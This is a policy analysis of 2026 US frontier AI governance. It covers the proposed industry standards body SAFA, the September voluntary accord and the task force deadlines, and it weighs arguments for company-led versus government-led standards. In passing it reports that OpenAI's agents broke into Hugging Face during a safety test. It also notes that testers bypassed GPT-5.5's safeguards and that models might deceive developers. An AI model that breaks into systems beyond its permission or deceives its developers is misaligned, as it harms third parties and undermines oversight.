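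Competition with China also affected the debate. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had just released its Kimi K3 model, which rivalled more expensive American systems. In response, officials sped up their work on clear rules to give American companies more certainty. But David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the president, blamed the Chinese advance on America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

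The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body. The draft probably grew out of Bessent's proposal, though the reports don't establish that the two were the same plan. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the plan failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. These explanations are compatible, since opposition from two powerful chief executives could have dissuaded officials from supporting the plan.

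According to the same account, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach an industry consensus on standards before the government got further involved. This is the clearest report of a companies-first policy in the United States, but it relies on anonymous sources and doesn't name who at the White House delivered the message.

### SAFA, the companies' own standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body on their own when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that the largest AI companies were working on such a body, AFP reported in eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

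The pressure on them had grown after a safety test in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. But Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a new standards body, according to Hadas Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would operate without government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

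The companies want it to concentrate on tests and audits, with less emphasis on general ethical principles, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The plan has four main parts:

- support for outside organisations that test models before deployment
- rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- detailed practices that turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into something a company can follow
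- qualifications for the independent auditors who examine models and laboratories

This would address several gaps in the government's own arrangements. For example, if SAFA specified a method for the external testing that companies promised in 2023, any two companies that claimed to have kept the promise would at least have used the same method. Rules on auditors would answer the complaint that the September accord doesn't define their qualifications.

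Stan notes that nobody has set out how SAFA would enforce its standards. FINRA can enforce its rules partly because the SEC supervises and backs it, but SAFA would copy FINRA's form without such a supervisor. SAFA might be able to expel a member, but a company outside a voluntary body can keep selling its models.

The working group also hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but according to 李, some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests. They would like SAFA to run additional ones. How the two would divide the work is unsettled, so a developer could go through similar tests twice, or each tester could leave a difficult area to the other.

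It is also unclear who would have to take part. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that this would let three companies write rules for their competitors.

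The founders' choice of candidates to lead the group suggests that they want influence in Washington even without formal supervision. The three companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界. Others under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet formally approached everyone on the list.

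In late September, SAFA was therefore a working group with a tentative name, a list of tasks and a target date, and it seems not to have launched by early December. This hardly counts as an industry consensus. Three companies had agreed that they needed standards, which is easier than agreeing on what a model must score before release.

The companies first sought a body with federal oversight and turned to self-regulation when that plan stalled. Stan also reports that in the same month OpenAI asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. The turn to company-led standards in 2026 was at least partly the government's choice, and some of the companies would have preferred that it play a bigger role.

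### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump met more than a dozen chief executives of AI and technology companies at the White House. According to Duball, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both. Kinnard (2026) reported in *'We can't stifle it'* that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House lunch, but Amazon isn't among the six signatories.

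Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies' leaders had drafted the list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The government brought the companies together and publicized the result, but there is little sign that officials contributed expertise to the text.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers in the accord: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

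Under the accord, each company adopts internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models, as quoted by Duball. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The accord doesn't specify what the controls must detect or how reliably.

**Internal monitoring.** Oversight staff get enough authority to keep models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways. This is the accord's most specific aim, and it describes the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. But a company can still overrule these staff.

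In an independent audit, an outside party assesses the company. Duball describes the requirements as broad, so an audit could examine a model's behaviour closely or confirm that the company has a written procedure.

An independent board committee reviews progress reports on the controls. This could matter a good deal in a company whose directors are willing to disagree with its chief executive. But the committee answers to the company, and the public may never learn what it concluded.

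None of the four layers requires a company to run a particular test, hold back a model that scores badly or give its results to the government. In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, which covered testing before release and information sharing. It is stronger on corporate governance, since the 2023 commitments had less to do with auditors and boards. It isn't clear whether anyone in the administration still expects companies to keep the 2023 commitments.

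The parties described the accord's force differently. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other". According to Scribner and colleagues, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, called the commitments voluntary. But Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that Johnson also spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short. Duball found no mechanism for enforcing the accord.

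Johnson may have meant lost reputation or later legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. But President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball. He also promised on the same day that the government wouldn't limit AI development, the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026). A company deciding how much to spend on compliance would have had reason to expect no penalty soon.

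### The task force and its deadlines

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

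At its first official meeting, the task force asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control and accountability of models. This is broader than the June order, which dealt with cyber capabilities, and it brings back two subjects that were prominent in 2023. But the council is only assessing the risks, and the task force could still leave the standards to the companies after receiving the report.

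The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan reports based on the White House's statement. The table lists these commitments and some important matters they do not cover.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, budget and power to stop a release |
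| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's qualifications, what the audit covers and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same at all six companies |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that checks whether the company is keeping its promises | Whether the meeting takes place, and what follows a bad review |

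Most of these are promises to set something up, which outsiders can check fairly easily. By January a journalist should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but much less easily whether the auditor has seen anything important. The promise of an internal team will probably change little at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had staff working on safety.

The standards due in January matter most for the question of sequencing. If the six companies write six different texts, the government will have waited for company standards without getting an industry consensus. SAFA could eventually turn them into a common text, but only three of the six companies support it.

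The companies have to choose auditors by the end of December, but SAFA hoped to launch around then or later. The companies will therefore probably hire their first auditors before SAFA has decided who is qualified. They could replace those auditors afterwards, but a company that is happy with its auditor may prefer to argue that SAFA's rules should fit that auditor.

### What officials have said about waiting

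No named official appears to have made a full public argument that the government should join only after the companies agree. The closest is a message the White House reportedly gave Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which set industry consensus as a condition and implied that the government might do more once the companies met it. Without a named speaker or a published text, it is hard to know whether this was a considered policy or a way to end an awkward conversation after the draft order failed.

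President Trump's remarks support self-regulation more generally. On 29 September he said that AI leaders "have to self-police" and that "we can't stifle" the technology, according to Kinnard. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. These statements don't indicate that the government will step in later, and they are consistent with the view that companies should police themselves permanently.

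President Trump gave one reason that bears on timing. He told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. If outsiders can't understand the models well enough to write rules for them, it makes sense to let the people who built them go first. But his own June order had told the NSA to measure what the models can do, and by July two companies had already been through government review. The argument may still have some force for standards, because writing a good standard is harder than running a test. It is a weak reason for the government to stay out of the drafting, though, since its testers could explain there what they had found.

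Zuckerberg, speaking for one of the companies, came closer than the president to treating the accord as a first stage. He said it was meant as a start and "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Johnson promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". Neither gave a date or a criterion for moving to the next stage.

The administration's position therefore has to be inferred mainly from its actions, which differed between standards and testing. It dropped the plan for a supervised standards body, left SAFA to three companies and let six companies write the accord. But it also built a classified testing process, reviewed models before release and kept a civilian testing centre, which by the autumn had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News. Because the self-regulation was public and the government testing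 was mostly secret, a casual observer could easily have missed the government's involvement.

This combination means that officials may know from classified tests that a control fails while the companies draft a standard that relies on it. The government can privately warn a company about its own model, but the warning doesn't reach the other companies or the auditors. If the administration wants to wait for a good industry standard, it has an interest in telling the drafters what its testers have learned, but the accord doesn't provide for this.

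It is also unclear what would end the wait, because the White House has not said which companies must agree, on what subjects, or whether silence from Meta or Amazon would count as dissent. The task force's 120 days end about two weeks after the companies' standards are due. That would be a natural time for the government to decide whether the standards are good enough, but the accord does not require it to make that decision.

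## The case for letting companies agree first

The fullest arguments for company-led standards come from legal scholars, since no named official has made the case at length. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI. They call the approach "second-best" because they doubt an ideal one exists, and compare it with regulation as it works in practice. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers private standards because a federal AI regulator would answer to the president. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step", but one that leaves other questions open.

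Mueller and Yoo, like Gadinis, still give the government a role. Their arguments mostly support delaying binding rules rather than keeping officials out of drafting standards.

### Expertise

The companies that build frontier models have the computing power to run them and employ many of the people who understand them best. Mueller and Yoo note that private salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000, which makes it hard for agencies to compete. Developers have also watched their own models fail and tried out fixes, so they know more about which safeguards work in practice. And a company that helped write a standard may follow it more conscientiously than one that had it imposed.

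An agency that tried to write a technical standard without the companies would therefore probably write a bad one. But this is a weak reason for the government to stay away, because it has expertise of its own. The National Security Agency, for example, knows more than most companies about what state-backed hackers can do, and in 2024 its staff helped judge how realistic the cyber tests were.

Mueller and Yoo also concede that companies can use their superior knowledge to steer a standard towards their interests, in ways that less technical participants would struggle to notice. Government testers who have worked with the same models are among the few outsiders who might notice. Mueller and Yoo hope that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application makers will keep one another in check because their interests differ. That seems reasonable for a broad standards body, but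 much less so for SAFA, which three model developers are setting up. Mueller and Yoo propose open bodies that include academics and civil society, so their proposal doesn't support an agreement among developers alone.

### Speed

Federal rules can take years to write, and an agency may have to repeat much of the process to change one. Mueller and Yoo give two examples of technology changing faster than legislation. European officials spent more than a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a specific use, then had to rework it after ChatGPT came out. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computation.

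Private bodies can respond faster because they don't need legal authority to meet or change a text. However, Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that many of these bodies have ended up with the same delays because of the procedures that make them legitimate. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers grew so frustrated with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardised the internet's basic protocols, that they left and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

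A handful of companies could probably move faster than either body, but partly by leaving out people whose objections take time to answer. It is hard to combine the speed of a small group with the legitimacy of an open process.

The argument from speed is a good reason to keep detailed numbers out of statutes. It has little bearing on whether governments should participate, since an agency can send an engineer to a committee without first making a rule. Government tests can also change quickly. UK AISI changed its set of apprentice-level cyber tasks between its tests of Sonnet and o1, which were only weeks apart.

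### Fixing a poor measure in place

A binding standard can do lasting damage if it measures the wrong thing. Companies have to follow it until the regulator changes it, even if they have found something better, and they have less reason to look for improvements. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption system that gave law enforcement a way to read messages. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government soon abandoned it.

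Mueller and Yoo's best historical example is the contest over internet standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The International Organization for Standardization, backed by many governments, planned a complete network architecture in advance. It was too complicated and lost to the protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which engineers had tried out in working systems before approving them. Mueller and Yoo also quote Judge Frank Easterbrook's advice from a 1996 article on internet law: "If you don't know what is best, let people make their own arrangements."

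This applies well to frontier AI, where the same model's score can change by ten percentage points between two rounds of testing. It may even apply to tests that nobody has to pass. If a government centre publishes the only well-known benchmark, companies may train their models to do well on it and auditors may copy it, even if nobody intended it as a standard. A government tester can reduce this risk by publishing several tests and replacing them often.

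But the ISO architecture failed mainly because its designers standardised too early. ISO isn't a government agency, and companies writing standards on their own could make the same mistake. The IETF's remedy was to test first, and governments can help with testing. So the argument supports delaying binding thresholds, and perhaps official benchmarks, until people have more experience with them, but it gives no reason to delay the experiments.

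### Political misuse

Gadinis makes the broadest argument. He takes as a warning what President Trump wrote in mid-September, that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, Gadinis writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Congress could create an AI regulator and call it independent, but the president could still fire its head.

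Such a regulator could delay a model from a company whose chief executive had criticised the president and approve a rival's. Outsiders might be unable to tell, especially if the tests were secret. Events in 2026 gave some grounds for this worry. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June without a published threshold, and testing staff at CAISSI reportedly answered informally to a White House office. The reports don't show that officials were punishing or favouring any company, but without a written rule that is hard to rule out.

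This is a reason to be careful about government testers as well as rule makers, since a political office could pressure either. It is a weaker objection to officials sitting on a drafting committee, because other members hear their proposals and can outvote them.

The argument also gives less reason to wait than it seems to, because a president who can interfere with an AI agency before the companies agree can still do so afterwards. An agreed text might help a little, since officials would have to explain any departure from it. But someone who takes the danger seriously should want a permanently independent standards body, and shouldn't expect company consensus alone to make it safe for the government to join.

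Gadinis wants an independent private board, with auditors to check companies against its standards. He argues that the companies already have much of what they need, such as safety frameworks, internal review committees and outside testing before release. But he says they have no one independent to check that they followed their own procedures. One of his examples of outside testing is by a public body, Britain's AI Security Institute, which found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch.

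His model is international accounting. The profession's own bodies set up a standards committee in 1973, and for about 25 years it was "a club". Even in this favourable example, the standards body became independent of the industry that paid for it only in 2001, after a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, refused to recognise its rules unless it changed.

### The threat that keeps companies honest

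Companies gain from some standards, such as those that let their products work together, but a safety standard can cost them money or delay a release, so they need another reason to follow it. Mueller and Yoo argue that companies will adopt strict standards mainly to avoid regulation. They advise the government to keep watching the industry, periodically review whether it needs to step in, and make the threat of regulation credible.

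President Trump has made the threat of regulation less credible by promising never to "stifle" AI. On the day of the accord, he pointed to another backstop, telling reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", as Kinnard reported. Mueller and Yoo make this argument more carefully: existing laws on negligence, defective products and discrimination already cover AI, and courts may treat a company's compliance with a good standard as evidence that it acted reasonably. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against firms that falsely claim to follow a standard.

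These laws give companies some reason to be careful even if Congress does nothing. But negligence law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, and a plaintiff has to show what the company did wrong. Mueller and Yoo's argument therefore depends on a government that stays informed and might act, so it fits badly with an administration that stays out of the drafting and promises not to regulate.

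### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

The companies-first position also assumes that companies can agree and will then do what they agreed to. The 2023 White House commitments are the most direct test of this assumption in AI. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently reviewed what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator with sufficient evidence. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them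 with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. Of the six companies in the September accord, all but xAI had also signed in 2023, and those five averaged 71 per cent.

| What companies promised in 2023 | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
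|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies did best on promises that required little of them, such as telling customers what a model can do, which is also good marketing. They averaged only 17 per cent on protecting model weights from theft, which is expensive and mostly invisible, and eleven companies scored zero.

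The 53 per cent is better understood as the share of the promises that the public could confirm. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, so a low score doesn't prove that it broke a commitment. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since some would have tested and reported anyway. The evidence is two years old.

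Still, a government deciding whether to rely on company promises needs to know whether companies keep them, and for about half of these promises, public evidence wasn't enough to tell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to vague commitments that included no way to monitor progress. The accord has the same weakness. It also gives internal oversight staff more authority, which resembles the trust and safety promise that only Google and Inflection could show they had kept.

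Two of the results depended on the government. OpenAI and Anthropic got their points for sharing information with the government because they had signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the institute's consortium. Early government participation made some voluntary promises easier to keep, or at least easier to verify.

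The White House meant the 2023 commitments to be temporary. According to its *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The six companies with the highest scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes guidance on this kind of work. But all six were in the first group to sign the commitments, so their practices may have fit the commitments better from the start.

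The Frontier Model Forum is the best evidence that competing AI companies can cooperate on safety without a government telling them to. According to its publication list, it has published briefs since October 2023 on red-teaming, security, safety evaluations and the contents of a company safety framework. It announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and its *Information Sharing* lists a May 2026 brief on incident reporting.

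The Frontier Model Forum's most important step towards a standard was a May 2025 brief on biological risks. The brief described "emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold", according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The threshold is the point at which a model's biological capabilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards.

It took the companies 22 months to get that far on one kind of risk, and the word "may" leaves much to each company's discretion. Four of the Frontier Model Forum's briefs from 2024 and 2025 have titles that begin with "Preliminary". The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) described outside assessment as a field where best practices "continue to evolve". A defender could fairly reply that this is sensible caution about a young science, but it also means that a government that waits for a finished industry standard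 may wait a long time.

In its founding statement, the Frontier Model Forum offered to "support and feed into" the work of the G7, the OECD and others, and planned to consult governments within weeks, rather than asking them to wait.

Agreement may also be harder to reach now than it was among the founders. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for leading companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, Kinnard reported. The five companies would probably find it much harder to agree on a threshold for holding back a model than to sign an accord that doesn't set one.

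### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

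Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out.
- **The political climate.** Federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussions of safety had made little progress.
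- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

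The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, and it promised risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said its models at the time didn't require outside review.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led the company to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's announcement, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them. This is probably the best evidence for letting companies go first, since legislators could build on something companies had already tried. Many outsiders thought Anthropic had later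 broken its commitments, Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that such promises from any AI company are worthless. That conclusion goes too far, given what the policy led to.

But Anthropic gave up the part that could have hurt it most. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that it reverse some of the change, and describes AI companies' frameworks generally as having "weak teeth". These frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

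Supporters of letting companies agree first can reply that Anthropic's promise failed because the company made it alone. If every leading developer had to pause at the same point, pausing would put each at less of a disadvantage. This is a good argument for a common standard, but each company would still need to trust the others to comply. Anthropic's reasons also don't suggest that companies could manage without government, since it wanted more federal engagement and needed help from security agencies for the strongest safeguards. The ambiguity of the thresholds, however, is a reason to wait before writing them into law.

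### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried a common code without penalties. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

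The programme specified what companies should do but set no pollution targets. In principle, using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste. Companies assessed themselves, the programme required no outside checks, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply. King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

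The study used a federal inventory to which factories must report their toxic emissions. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

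Firms with higher emissions than predicted were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is a standard deviation among comparable plants. The gap was small and no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster.

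The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But in King and Lenox's firm-level estimates, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about two for members. Without a comparison group, members' falling emissions might have made the programme look like a great success.

King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A company with a poor record can join to look respectable, and a member can adopt the code without doing what it requires. Both could happen in an AI standards body, where outsiders find it even harder to see what a company does. King and Lenox could do the study only because federal law made factories report their emissions. California requires the largest AI developers to report serious incidents, but those reports won't show how well a safeguard works when nothing has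 gone wrong.

However, a few frontier developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms can. The study also covers only toxic emissions in one industry. It can't show whether the government should enter before or after companies agree, because the government was already collecting the data. The study is evidence against relying on a code without penalties, whoever writes it.

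King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which one scholar judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had few companies and little competition, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could step in against a company that cheated. Frontier AI also has few leading companies, but they compete intensely and no comparable regulator enforces their promises.

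### Whether outside auditors would fix this

Defenders of the accord can point out that it includes outside auditors, which the early Responsible Care programme lacked. The chemical industry once made a similar reply. A representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme required third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

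King later thought the changes had helped. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with adding outside checks and a way to discipline firms. He also reports newer research finding that participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

Later studies that tested the checks directly are less encouraging. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared participating plants with others, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification may still have helped,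 but a large and consistent benefit should have been easier to detect.

The industry's own figures can't settle the matter. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but does not compare members with other companies.

The results may be weak because an auditor can confirm that a company has the right procedures without learning whether those procedures reduce harm. The accord's auditors could face the same problem, since the accord doesn't require them to test a model. They would be more useful if they had to measure how often the controls fail and publish the results, and if companies faced consequences for failing the audit. The companies could add these terms themselves, but so far they haven't.

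## The case for government involvement from the start

People who want government involved from the start make two claims. The modest claim is that public experts should test frontier models and help draft standards now, while the science is unsettled. The strong claim is that the law should already require government testing before release. Microsoft moved from the modest claim to the strong one within a year. In May 2026 it made voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. In December it asked Congress to make government testing mandatory for the most advanced models.

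A good argument for involving government early can leave open whether the law should require it. If a government laboratory knows something about nuclear weapons that a company doesn't, the company has a reason to invite the laboratory to test its model, and might do so without any law.

### Why public experts should test and draft now

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and the results it publishes, so it can give a misleading picture without lying. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a cyberattack on each try. A developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10 per cent. A tester that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, as the American institute did in 2024, should expect about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). The higher figure is more relevant because attackers can usually try more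 than once, but the lower one makes the model look safer.

Outsiders often can't check what developers say about their AI systems. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that everyone else depends almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. According to Tech Policy Press, nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, and most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

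This shows the need for an independent tester, but the tester could be a private organisation such as METR. The more specific reason to involve governments is that they hold classified knowledge of threats. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which details the model must get right. Governments keep much of this knowledge secret for nuclear weapons, and some of it for biological weapons and state hacking. A company can't write a good test without it, and a government that shared it with the company would be spreading the secrets it wants to protect. But a government agency whose staff have security clearance can write the questions, run them on the model and give the company only a score or a warning.

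Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants the intelligence agencies to be involved in any review of a frontier model. Sexton notes that private auditors would find it harder to get classified information.

The same knowledge could improve a standard. Company engineers might set a threshold too high because they don't know which pieces of a weapon real attackers are missing. An official on the drafting committee could tell them the threshold is wrong, but perhaps not why. The other members would have to take the official's word for it, which fits poorly with an open process where everyone can examine an objection. Classified knowledge also covers only some of the dangers. Intelligence agencies know a lot about foreign hackers, but they have no obvious advantage in judging whether a model will deceive its own developer.

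The modest claim is hard to reject, since companies can still ignore what the public experts tell them. Its main weakness is funding. CAISI had a budget of $15 million in July 2026, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out the AI Action Plan, Axios reported. At the $800,000 salaries that some new AI PhDs command, $15 million would pay for 18 of them and leave little for computing power. Congress could fix this by raising the budget, but waiting for companies to agree would not help.

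### Why the law might have to require it

The oldest argument for compulsory testing is that a dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the company. Suppose that an extra month of testing costs a developer $100 million in lost sales and removes a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion disaster. The month is worth it for society, because it prevents $500 million in expected damage. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If courts could recover only $5 billion from the developer, its own expected loss would be $50 million, and it would save money by releasing the model without the extra testing.

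These numbers are invented, but the gap exists whenever the damage could exceed what the company can pay or victims can't trace it to the model. A Brookings article on AI competition and safety predicts a "race to the bottom" without enforceable standards, in which some companies cut corners and everyone else bears the consequences. Stricter liability would narrow the gap and might be enough for moderate harms. But liability works badly for a disaster that kills many people or bankrupts the company, so the case for checks before release is strongest for the worst risks.

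Competition adds a second problem. Five developers might each be willing to spend two more months on testing only if the other four did too. A joint pledge helps only a little, because any of them could quietly break it and it wouldn't cover newcomers. A law binds them all on the same date. Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause fits this pattern, since an executive explained the decision partly by what competitors were doing.

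Some developers now ask for such a law themselves. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI is pushing for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. The request alone is weak evidence of motive. A company might make it because it wants to be more careful but can't afford to do so alone, or because it is large and can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than its rivals.

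Sexton grants that most laboratories cooperate with voluntary testing, but points out that they can withdraw at any time. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to withdraw, so voluntary testing may miss the models that most need it.

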